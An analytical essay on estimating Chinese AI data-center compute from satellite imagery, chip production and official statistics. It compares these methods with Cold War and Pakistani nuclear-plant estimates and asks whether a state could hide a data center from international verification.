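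State media are useful for finding sites but less useful for establishing when they began operating. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua carried by People's Daily, reports that the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab base had been operating since October 2024. Epoch AI's record describes an image from February 2025 in which none of the five buildings at VNET's campus had a complete roof. Xinhua may have meant another VNET site in the city. If it meant this one, the date was wrong by months, and an analyst could find the error only from the image.

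Investment totals are even harder to use. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) by the end of 2025. The Xinhua article gives just over 200 billion yuan for about 20 leading private computing companies across all of Inner Mongolia. The two figures cover different investors and probably different stages of spending, so neither shows how much has been built.

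Officials can stop publishing any of these documents or block foreign access to them. An analyst could still follow construction from images, but would have to replace reported values, such as the 76% occupancy at Horinger, with guesses.

### Checking announcements against chip supply

The number of chips Huawei can make limits how many large sites can exist, so analysts have a check that doesn't depend on local documents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100e. Fast memory is the main constraint on Huawei, which has relied heavily on foreign stockpiles and smuggled parts.

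TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (September 2026) described a data center that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was building for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. The chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has now. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026, so DeepSeek would need half of them. The plan is possible if DeepSeek gets priority or takes delivery over a longer period, but the site is unlikely to fill up quickly.

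Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports a much larger claim about another Chinese AI developer. At Horinger's roughly 1,500 watts of IT power per chip, 1 GW of IT power would supply about 665,000 chips, or 44% of Huawei's expected production for the year. If the gigawatt is facility power, it would still supply about 475,000 chips at a peak PUE of 1.4. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to be as large as Horinger or larger, VNET's campus and Huawei's own site at Wuhu. They could have missed another site of that size, but they are very unlikely to have missed one more than four times as large. The gigawatt more likely includes capacity that Z.ai has yet to fill with chips.

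### Do the official totals fit?

Chinese officials report national and regional computing capacity in petaflops or exaflops (EFLOPS; one exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). A chip's rating depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it works with. An H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a total without a stated precision is hard to interpret.

| Official figure | Amount | Precision | H100e, if 16-bit |
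|---|---|---|---|
| National target for AI computing in 2025 | 105 EFLOPS | Apparently 32-bit | – |
| National total, June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 16-bit | 796,000 |
| National total, end of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | Unclear | 1.61 million |
| Inner Mongolia, August 2026 | 363 EFLOPS | Unclear | 367,000 |

A government plan translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing by 2025, with 35% of it (about 105 EFLOPS) for AI. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the 300 EFLOPS as a 32-bit figure, while *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives the June total of 788 EFLOPS as a 16-bit figure. The June total appears to be more than seven times the AI target, but most or all of the excess could come from comparing a 16-bit figure with a 32-bit one.

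The official totals for June and December 2025 probably count different things. The December total comes from a government speech that a reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk puts the computing capacity inside China at about 1.8 million H100e, only about 10% more than the December total would imply. But the official total would have had to grow by about 800,000 H100e in six months, and new chips could hardly account for that. Huawei's entire production for 2025 was at most about 610,000 H100e, even if every chip was a 910C, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling that year is 312,000. The research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year, according to Tao.

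The figure for Inner Mongolia is easier to test against individual sites. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and VNET's campus add up to 204,000 H100e. If the official 363,000 petaflops is a 16-bit figure, these two sites have 56% of the region's computing. If it is an 8-bit figure, the regional total is only about 183,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's estimate for the two sites alone. So either the official figure is 16-bit, which seems more likely, or Epoch AI's estimates are too high. If VNET's campus were 76% occupied, as Horinger is, the two sites would have about 174,000 H100e, slightly less than the lower regional total. The comparison supports the rough size of Epoch AI's estimates but can't confirm them.

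Electricity use provides another check. According to People's Daily, computing in Ulanqab used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and was expected to use 9 billion in 2026. Those totals equal average loads of 491 MW and 1,027 MW. If VNET's campus ran at 60–80% of capacity, Epoch AI's usual range, and had a peak PUE of 1.4, it would draw about 190 to 250 MW, roughly a fifth of the average load expected for 2026.

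The city's total can't be converted into AI chips in the same way. At a PUE of 1.4, an average load of 1,027 MW leaves 734 MW for computers. If all of that power went to 910Cs at VNET's ratio, Ulanqab alone would have over 400,000 H100e, more than the official total for the whole region. Much of the electricity must therefore go to ordinary servers or less efficient chips, unless the forecast for 2026 was too high.

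National inventories have a different problem, because many Chinese AI data centers are small. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy institute SCSP, cites a Chinese count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. It also identifies more than 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity. If both figures cover roughly the same sites and the capacity is measured for 16-bit numbers, the average site has about 3,000 H100e and would need only about 6 MW at Horinger's ratio. Analysts working from satellite images are unlikely to find most of those sites.

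The official total for June 2025 was higher than the projected capacity in that inventory, even though the projection includes unbuilt sites. Strider and SCSP may have missed many sites, or the official total may include older machines that don't count towards AI data-center capacity. The official total can't serve as ground truth for the satellite estimates until officials explain what it includes.

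Horinger, VNET's campus and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. Site-level work on these campuses is therefore weak evidence for the national total, and chip sales and trade records are better. Epoch AI analyzed customs records and found that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 9% of the world total it uses. ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

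### Empty racks

Many reports describe Chinese data centers as half empty, which would make estimates based on installed cooling too high. Everlyn and colleagues agree that vacancy is high but argue that China is also short of data centers suited to AI. Most older Chinese facilities served many small customers, and developers built too many of these facilities. They often can't supply the large blocks of power that AI companies want for dense racks.

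This distinction helps analysts because the two kinds of building look different from above. An empty older facility usually has too little cooling for AI and would be left out of the estimate, as the North zone at Horinger was. A densely cooled new building that has not received all its chips is harder to assess, because nothing on the roof would show whether 50% or 100% of the racks were full. With half the racks full, Horinger's three running buildings would have about 53,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

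The 76% that Epoch AI uses is an average for a zone that contains other data centers. Huawei makes its own chips and has a strong incentive to fill its own AI buildings first, so the true share could be higher. But Building 5 opened only in August and may still have been filling up. A rack in use could also hold ordinary servers or idle chips.

Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has more than 24 GW of data center capacity and say that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Their firm sells the model behind the figure and shares most of the detail only with customers. Multiplying the 24 GW by Horinger's ratio would give more than 11 million H100e, about six times ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. Most of that capacity evidently either isn't for AI chips or doesn't have them installed yet.

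### Computing rented abroad

Even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss much of the computing that Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies can remotely use about 1.03 million H100e in other countries, more than a third of its 2.8 million total. The 90% range for this overseas computing is 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle.

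A map of AI computing by location is a poor guide to which country's companies can use it. An analyst could estimate the power of a data center in Johor, Malaysia, as easily as one in Abilene, and documents might show that an American company owned the chips. But neither the satellite image nor the documents would reveal that a Chinese company was using them. Conversely, Apple has built computing infrastructure in Ulanqab, China.

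Rented computing is also growing fast. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese companies would have remote access to about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Everlyn and colleagues expect the largest Chinese internet companies to double the data center capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. If those forecasts are right, satellite estimates of sites inside China will cover a shrinking share of the computing Chinese developers can use.

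ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this foreign capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed and is probably right. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data center, so the distance to China makes little difference. The reader suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

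Contracts and customer records would reveal more than satellite images about how much computing Chinese firms rent from cloud companies. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none gave a figure. ChinaTalk recommends a "know your customer" rule, which would make cloud companies identify the people and firms renting their chips. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024.

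## What happened when secret nuclear plants were sized the same way?

Intelligence agencies and independent researchers sized secret nuclear plants from their power lines and cooling towers long before anyone did this for data centers. Enriching uranium used to take enormous amounts of electricity, and a reactor that makes plutonium gives off a lot of heat, so both needed large outdoor equipment. Two of these estimates, for plants in the Soviet Union and Pakistan, are good tests of the method because neither government would describe the plants and analysts later got better evidence to compare with the original figures. Estimates of Chinese data centers have had very little checking of that kind.

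### A censored photograph of the Urals grid

In August 1958, Charles Reeves, who worked for the CIA and had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the room in Sverdlovsk where dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A large wall diagram showed power stations, substations and lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the edges.

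*The Decryption of a Picture*, which his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt published inside the CIA in 1967, describes how Reeves used the photograph to estimate the electricity reaching three secret sites. The site at Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, and the one at Kyshtym made plutonium. The CIA knew only that the third, near Nizhnyaya Tura, had some atomic purpose.

The CIA assumed that a plant's output of bomb material was proportional to the power it consumed. This was reasonable for Verkh Neyvinsk, which used gaseous diffusion. In that process, compressors force uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and each barrier enriches it very slightly. The assumption is weaker for a plutonium reactor, which uses electricity mainly to pump cooling water.

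CIA economists were meanwhile trying to estimate the region's total electricity generation and subtract what ordinary users consumed. With this method, a small error in the total becomes a large error in the remainder. A later photographic study in the CIA's files put the region's capacity at about 6,500 MW. A 5% error in that total would be 325 MW, more than twice what Reeves eventually estimated for Kyshtym. Reeves instead tried to follow the power lines to each site.

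Reeves started with the most unusual panel on the board. Its transmission lines were connected the same way as those in a Soviet trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, so he identified the panel as Kama. Soviet publications also gave the routes of the high-voltage lines from Kama to Sverdlovsk and beyond, which let him follow the lines across the board and identify four more panels.

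Reeves could then test his reading of the symbols. A British delegation had visited two power stations in the region in 1957 and found five generators at one and eight at the other. The panels he had matched to those stations had five and eight dots in the expected place. The dots probably stood for generators, so he could use them to count the generators at stations no Western visitor had described.

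The picture did not show the lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Verkh Neyvinsk. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, not Sverdlovsk. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon later showed that the line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The power station evidently existed to supply the two atomic sites.

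By then, Reeves knew that three 220-kilovolt lines and seven 110-kilovolt lines fed Verkh Neyvinsk, and he knew which power stations supplied them. He calculated how the stations' output would divide among the connected lines. In April 1959, he estimated the supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, for Kyshtym and up to 100 MW for Nizhnyaya Tura.

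Three months later, a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, though clouds hid Kyshtym. The photographs showed that Reeves's figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high, which would make the better figure roughly 910 MW, well inside his margin of error. The check was also an estimate, and Lowenhaupt was describing his own office's success. But the photographs were a real test because they showed equipment that Reeves had never seen.

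They also confirmed that the dots on the substation panels were switches, as Reeves had thought. If the dots had been transformers, he could have estimated the power from the panels alone. He couldn't tell from switches how much power flowed through them, so he was right to use the lines and generating stations instead.

Most of Lowenhaupt's evidence came from documents. He lists 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Soviet engineers published enough about their work for a patient reader to reconstruct the Urals grid, even though the Soviet Union treated it as secret.

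### From electricity to uranium

Reeves had estimated electricity, but the CIA wanted to know how much uranium the plant could enrich, which depended on the technology inside. If a diffusion plant needs 600,000 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, then running at 1,000 MW all year it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and make about 14.6 tonnes. Gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it very fast, need a twentieth of the electricity or less. With the same power, they could make more than 290 tonnes a year.

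The Soviet Union was about to make that change. *From Centrifuges to Batteries and 3D Printers*, an article by the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, dates the decision to 1958, the year the photograph appeared. All four Soviet enrichment plants began with diffusion, according to *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011). Centrifuges started to replace it in 1964, and the transition lasted until the early 1990s. An analyst who still assumed diffusion could have seen a plant's electricity use fall and concluded that it was making less uranium, even though its output had risen.

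The total stockpile is even harder to estimate, because it depends on decades of production. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) puts Russia's highly enriched uranium at about 950 tonnes in 2008 and describes independent estimates as accurate to no better than ±30%. That margin of error is wider than the one in Reeves's estimate of a single plant's power supply, made nearly half a century earlier.

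### Khushab: the five-meter ring

Pakistan's first plutonium reactor, at Khushab in Punjab, began operating in 1998. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, put its thermal power at about 50 MW in *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000). The institute judged from the size of the cooling towers that they could remove 50 to 100 MW of heat, which was consistent with that figure.

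A few years later, a second reactor was under construction nearby. It had no cooling towers yet, but its building also had no roof, so a satellite image from June 2005 showed a round metal object about 5 meters wide inside. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium*, published by the same institute, Albright and Brannan (2006) identified the object as the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel. They estimated that a heavy-water reactor with a vessel that size could produce more than 1,000 MW of heat.

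Such a reactor makes about 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day, so the annual output would be:

1,000 MW × 220 days × 1 g = 220 kg

Albright and Brannan estimated output at over 200 kg a year, enough for 40 to 50 nuclear weapons. They warned that the power estimate was uncertain without confirmation from Pakistan.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006), arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis tried to reproduce the calculation. If heat per cubic meter is constant, a vessel three times as large in every dimension has 27 times the power, which would turn 50 MW into 1,350 MW. But the image showed only the new vessel's width. Lewis noted that the calculation also required the old vessel's volume, which he couldn't find published, and that it assumed both reactors had the same design.

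Albright and Brannan (2006) replied to critics in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* by comparing the ring with the reactor vessels at the Savannah River plant in the United States, which were about the same size. The comparison also shows that size is a weak guide to power. The Savannah River reactors were first rated at about 300 MW, and within a decade their operators had raised that to over 2,000 MW. Even if the ring was the vessel, estimates of the reactor's power based on its diameter could differ by a factor of seven.

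The more serious problem was that the ring probably wasn't the vessel. In *What is the Size of Khushab II?*, Cochran (2006) argued that it was an iron radiation shield and that a smaller vessel would go inside. Canada's NRX reactor, which produced 42 MW, had a vessel 2.7 meters wide inside a concrete shield with an inner diameter of about 5.3 meters. India's similar CIRUS reactor had iron shielding rings between 4.7 and 5.4 meters across. Cochran concluded that the new reactor would produce 40 to 100 MW.

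Albright and Brannan replied that builders normally install the vessel first and the shield afterwards. They had also seen metal rings piled outside, which a crane later lifted into the building. Cochran found that all the comparable vessels he examined were made in factories, and that the base for NRX's shield had to be in place before its vessel. Both sides accepted the measurement of about 5 meters, and a sharper image would have improved it without showing whether the object was a vessel or a shield.

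They also agreed that the size of the building was a poor guide to a reactor's power. One reactor hall at Savannah River was only about 19 meters across inside, while the hall of India's Dhruva reactor measures 46 by 35 meters. Yet the Savannah River reactors eventually had more than 20 times Dhruva's power.

The supply of heavy water should have raised doubts about the larger figure. Albright and Brannan wrote in their own report that a 1,000 MW reactor might need 100 to 150 tonnes of it, while Pakistan's plant at Khushab could make about 13 tonnes a year. Filling the reactor would have taken 8 to 12 years of production, which they mentioned as a possible reason for the slow construction.

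Uranium supply was another constraint. *Patton on Pakistan's U Supply* (2012) puts domestic production at about 40 tonnes a year and assumes that each tonne yields 1,000 megawatt-days of heat in the Khushab reactors. On that assumption, running at 1,000 MW for 220 days a year would require 220 tonnes, more than five times what Pakistan mined. Stocks could have covered the shortfall only briefly. A claim about the size of a Chinese data center can be checked in the same way, by comparing the chips it would need with Huawei's production.

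### What the cooling towers showed

Cochran expected the cooling system to settle the dispute once Pakistan built it. He used Russian figures from the 1950s, which showed that a cooling tower could remove at most 0.093 to 0.116 MW of heat per square meter. The towers at the first reactor covered about 580 square meters, so they could remove at most 54 to 67 MW. By the same figures, a 1,000 MW reactor would need roughly 8,600 to 10,800 square meters. Cochran said that if Pakistan instead built 8 to 16 tower sections of about 70 square meters each, the new reactor would be between 50 and 100 MW.

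Tamara Patton, then a graduate student taught by Lewis, did the more careful measurement. Lewis (2011), in *Patton on Khushab*, quotes a US official's description of how she measured the buildings in Google Earth, calculated their dimensions with basic trigonometry and built 3D models of them in a free program. Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, then used the horizontal area of the cooling towers to estimate how much heat they could remove. She estimated 40 to 90 MW for each of the three completed reactors.

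Her summary of the work gives 46 MW for the second reactor at 70% of capacity, which corresponds to about 66 MW at full power. The estimates for that reactor compare as follows:

| Source | Basis | Heat at full power |
|---|---|---|
| Albright and Brannan, July 2006 | Ring identified as the vessel | Over 1,000 MW |
| US State Department, August 2006 | Not stated | Less than a tenth of that estimate |
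| Cochran, September 2006 | Ring identified as a shield | 40–100 MW |
| Patton, 2012 | Area of the cooling towers | About 66 MW, as an upper limit |
| Expert consulted by the institute, reported in 2015 | Not stated | About 100 MW, perhaps more |

The State Department presumably had secret information, but it also had a political reason to prefer a low estimate of the reactor's size. Lewis noted in 2006 that the Bush administration was trying to get a nuclear agreement with India through Congress, and news of a huge new Pakistani nuclear weapons reactor would have been unwelcome. Patton's measurement is more useful because anyone with the images can repeat it.

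However, nobody outside Pakistan has a published figure to check the estimate against. Patton treats her results as upper limits because the cooling systems may be larger than necessary or the reactors may run below capacity. In Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015), Mansoor Ahmed, a Pakistani specialist on the country's nuclear program, called it "speculative at best" to infer higher power from extra cooling towers. He also said that slightly enriched fuel could raise a reactor's power, which satellite images might not reveal.

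Ahmed's objection is relevant to whether the later reactors are twice as powerful as the first. It doesn't make the 1,000 MW estimate plausible, because a reactor can't run for long if it produces ten times as much heat as its cooling system can remove. Similarly, the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 was enough evidence to reject a claim of 1 GW, but not to show whether the last few thousand chips were in place.

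Some plants have no cooling towers to measure. The plutonium complex at Kyshtym stood beside a lake partly because Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, worried in 1945 that steam from cooling towers would reveal the complex. In *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Bukharin quotes Kurchatov's letter asking to move the site.

### Knowing the size but not the use

It was much harder to tell whether the Khushab reactors were running. The institute checked the first reactor with Landsat thermal images from July 1999, but the result was inconclusive, even though Pakistan had announced more than a year earlier that the reactor was operating. For the second reactor, *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers* (Brannan, 2010) relied on an image from December 31, 2009, in which steam seemed to blur some of the fan blades. Brannan concluded only that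 the reactor had reached some initial stage of operation.

Steam was also the evidence that the fourth reactor was running in January 2015. Thirteen months later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Three Khushab Reactors Operational* (2016) counted three of the four as operational. A plume shows that a reactor was producing heat when the satellite passed, but the reactor's plutonium production depends on its total heat output over the year.

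Even a full record of the reactors' heat wouldn't show what Pakistan was making, because, according to Ahmed, operators could use any of them partly or wholly to make tritium, a gas that boosts the power of nuclear weapons. In the Urals, Reeves estimated the electricity supply to Nizhnyaya Tura without knowing what the site did. The U-2 photographs suggested that it made and stored weapons. Bukharin later wrote that it had also produced highly enriched uranium until the late 1950s, so its purpose was changing at about the time Reeves made his estimate.

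Chinese missile silos present the same difficulty. In *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026), open-source researchers describe finding 320 new silos in 2021, which US Strategic Command quickly confirmed. The images showed how many missiles the silos could hold, but not how many were inside.

### Where the comparison with data centers fails

A Khushab-type reactor makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. This ratio hardly changes over time because the same nuclear reactions produce both, so analysts could use the same figure in 2000 and 2015. Soviet enrichment did become far more efficient, but the change took almost 30 years.

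AI chips change much faster than enrichment technology did. Nvidia was selling H100s and the much more efficient GB200s at the same time, and the chips a Chinese site might hold differ about sixfold in computing capacity per megawatt. Estimating a Chinese data center's computing capacity is therefore more like sizing a Soviet enrichment plant during the switch to centrifuges, without knowing which halls already had them.

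A diffusion plant also runs at a nearly constant load, so Reeves could treat its power supply as a fair measure of its production. Data centers have idle chips, empty racks and periods of maintenance, so two sites with the same capacity can do very different amounts of work.

Data center analysts have some advantages over those who sized secret nuclear plants. The Khushab ring was about seven pixels wide in a 70 cm image, but Korda reports that several companies now offer images at 25 cm or better. Large companies also repeat their designs, so Epoch AI can test its cooling model at American sites with known capacities before using it in China.

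Korda also describes an unusually accurate outside estimate. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had calculated that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads when the government declassified the true number, 5,113, in 2010. But Kristensen's sources include budget documents, treaty disclosures and freedom of information requests. An analyst studying a Chinese data center has far fewer such documents, so the American result is a poor guide to how accurate an estimate there would be.

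## Could a state hide a large data center?

The analysts who estimated the size of the Soviet and Pakistani nuclear plants already knew where the plants were. With a hidden data center, analysts would have to find the site before they could count its fans. A state probably couldn't keep a gigawatt data center secret for long, but researchers can't rule out hidden sites of tens of megawatts, which could hold tens of thousands of H100e.

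### Two views about different sizes

Epoch AI gives two reasons why gigawatt-scale data centers are hard to keep secret. Their large cooling systems must be outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Building one also takes thousands of people from many organizations, and vetting them all is difficult. Stargate Abilene, for example, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks it is somewhat misleading to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb program, as people often do.

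Epoch AI was writing mainly about companies that might want to protect their data centers, not about governments trying to evade an agreement. The argument about people is weaker for an opaque state, which can punish workers who talk and stop newspapers from printing what they say. The argument about cooling applies anywhere, but both arguments are weaker for smaller sites. If the workforce were proportional to power, a 100 MW site built like Abilene would need only about 250 workers.

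Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are less confident that outsiders would find a large site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner is actively hiding them, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has estimated how many chips China could secretly set aside in the year before an agreement with the United States. The estimate, as quoted in a reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), is that a competent effort could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000. A median of 1.5 million H100e also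 appears in the comments, but it describes a future with far more chips and doesn't account for the chance of detection. Members of the group had different intuitions about the question, and the group says its uncertainty is substantial.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different amounts of power. At the ratio Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2, 1 GW of IT power supports nearly 1.2 million H100e. At the same ratio, 100,000 H100e need about 85 MW and 10,000 need 8.5 MW. At the ratio for Huawei's Horinger campus, those two smaller clusters would need about 210 MW and 21 MW. A state that relied on less efficient domestic chips would therefore have to hide a much larger site for the same computing capacity.

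### The test behind the 10 MW threshold

The main evidence on how small a site satellites can reveal comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four test sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Clymer had no test site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so his results don't show that detection fails at exactly 10 MW. The limit could be anywhere in that range, or the classifier could miss some larger sites that weren't in the sample.

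Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites there were, and a perfect score is stronger evidence of a low miss rate when there are more sites. If there were 20, a classifier that misses 14% of such sites would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. If there were 100, a classifier that misses 3% would have about the same chance.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100e, which they equate with 10 MW, rests on this one analysis. They argue that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size. It doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, because other researchers might find smaller ones with more effort and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities.

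The threshold also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. A classifier that recognizes ordinary data centers hasn't been tested on hidden ones, which is the most important test when a state is trying to evade detection.

### How many false alarms would a national search produce?

Recognizing known data centers is much easier than searching a whole country, because a search also has to reject a huge number of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier, but a hypothetical example shows why the rate matters. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, including 100 data centers above 10 MW, and a classifier finds all 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, it will produce 999 false alarms, and only about one in 11 flagged buildings will be a data center above 10 MW.

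| False-alarm rate | Buildings wrongly flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

If analysts already knew about 99 of the data centers, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would leave them with 1,000 buildings to check for the one they didn't know about. Analysts could rule out many of these with sharper images, but any still in doubt would need other evidence or an inspection.

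A second, independent check would shorten the list. If electricity records also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, only about 10 of the 999 false alarms would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity use and visible features as independent, but the two are not entirely independent, because a computer-chip factory can have both large chillers and a steady electrical load. The real reduction would therefore probably be smaller.

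The buildings left on the list might still be ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is likely an undercount. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. That seems slightly too pessimistic for large sites, since Cottier and Bye used cooling equipment to tell the two apart at Horinger.

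According to the Federation of American Scientists report, a fully automated search is still some way off, partly because training a reliable detector would require many images.

### Why small sites look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the threshold by describing the cooling equipment at three sizes, allowing about 1 kilowatt per H100e:

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other buildings with similar equipment |
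|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100e can fit in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard a group of cooling towers beside such a small building as anomalous.

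Even at a rate of 3%, a country with a million small commercial buildings would have 30,000 with a cooling tower. The size of the equipment is a better clue than its presence. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the tall arrays on the ground at a 10 MW site look different from the small units on some commercial roofs.

Their argument also depends too heavily on cooling towers. Air-cooled chillers aren't confined to small facilities, since Abilene and Colossus 2 use them at hundreds of megawatts. A 10 MW site with the same type of cooling would need only about six 2 MW chillers, making it much less conspicuous than Colossus 2, which had about 120 in late summer 2025.

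A data center of 1,000 H100e is hard to identify because many other buildings use the same equipment, such as central chillers, which serve 19% of the floor space in US commercial buildings. At 100 H100e, the computers fit in a 12-meter container and need no distinctive cooling. Sharper images wouldn't help much, because they would show the same ordinary equipment in more detail. Drones and airplanes have the same limitation, and the state being watched can refuse them access to its airspace.

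Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as data centers get smaller. Data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but an analyst could confuse a 10 MW data center with a paper mill, a chemical plant or a bitcoin mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 0.1 MW, a data center's load resembles those of a great many businesses that use refrigeration or operate overnight.

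A detection threshold in megawatts is more stable than one in H100 equivalents (H100e), because more efficient chips let a state fit more computing into a building of the same visible size.

### What chip supply can rule out

Analysts can also approach the question from the other direction, by asking how many chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's ownership data, which covers 20.2 million "chips". These are evidently H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100e at roughly 25% of the world total. The total breaks down as follows:

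| Owner | Computing capacity | What Epoch AI knows |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million H100e | The company, but often not the building |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million H100e | The country, but not the individual companies |
| Others | 3.36 million H100e | Some types of owner, but no full breakdown |

The last two categories make up the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch AI hasn't traced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave on the order of a million untraced. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

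The step from 4.5 million to 1 million is a judgment rather than a calculation, and the underlying data can shift by as much as the resulting 1 million. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI corrected an overcount of around 1 million H100e in its "Other" category, caused by failing to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips. The interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. Subtracting one large, uncertain number from another leaves a remainder that is much less certain than either.

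Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of this capacity to named companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located only 15% of the total in specific data centers. Its database has grown since then, but estimated coverage is still below half. A government that controls its companies could use chips with known owners in a secret facility, so the capacity without a traced owner isn't an upper limit on what such a state could hide.

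Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100e were sent to China in violation of US rules by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected cases, is 660,000. Nvidia recorded revenue when it sold those chips, so they were presumably counted in the world total, but under the wrong owner.

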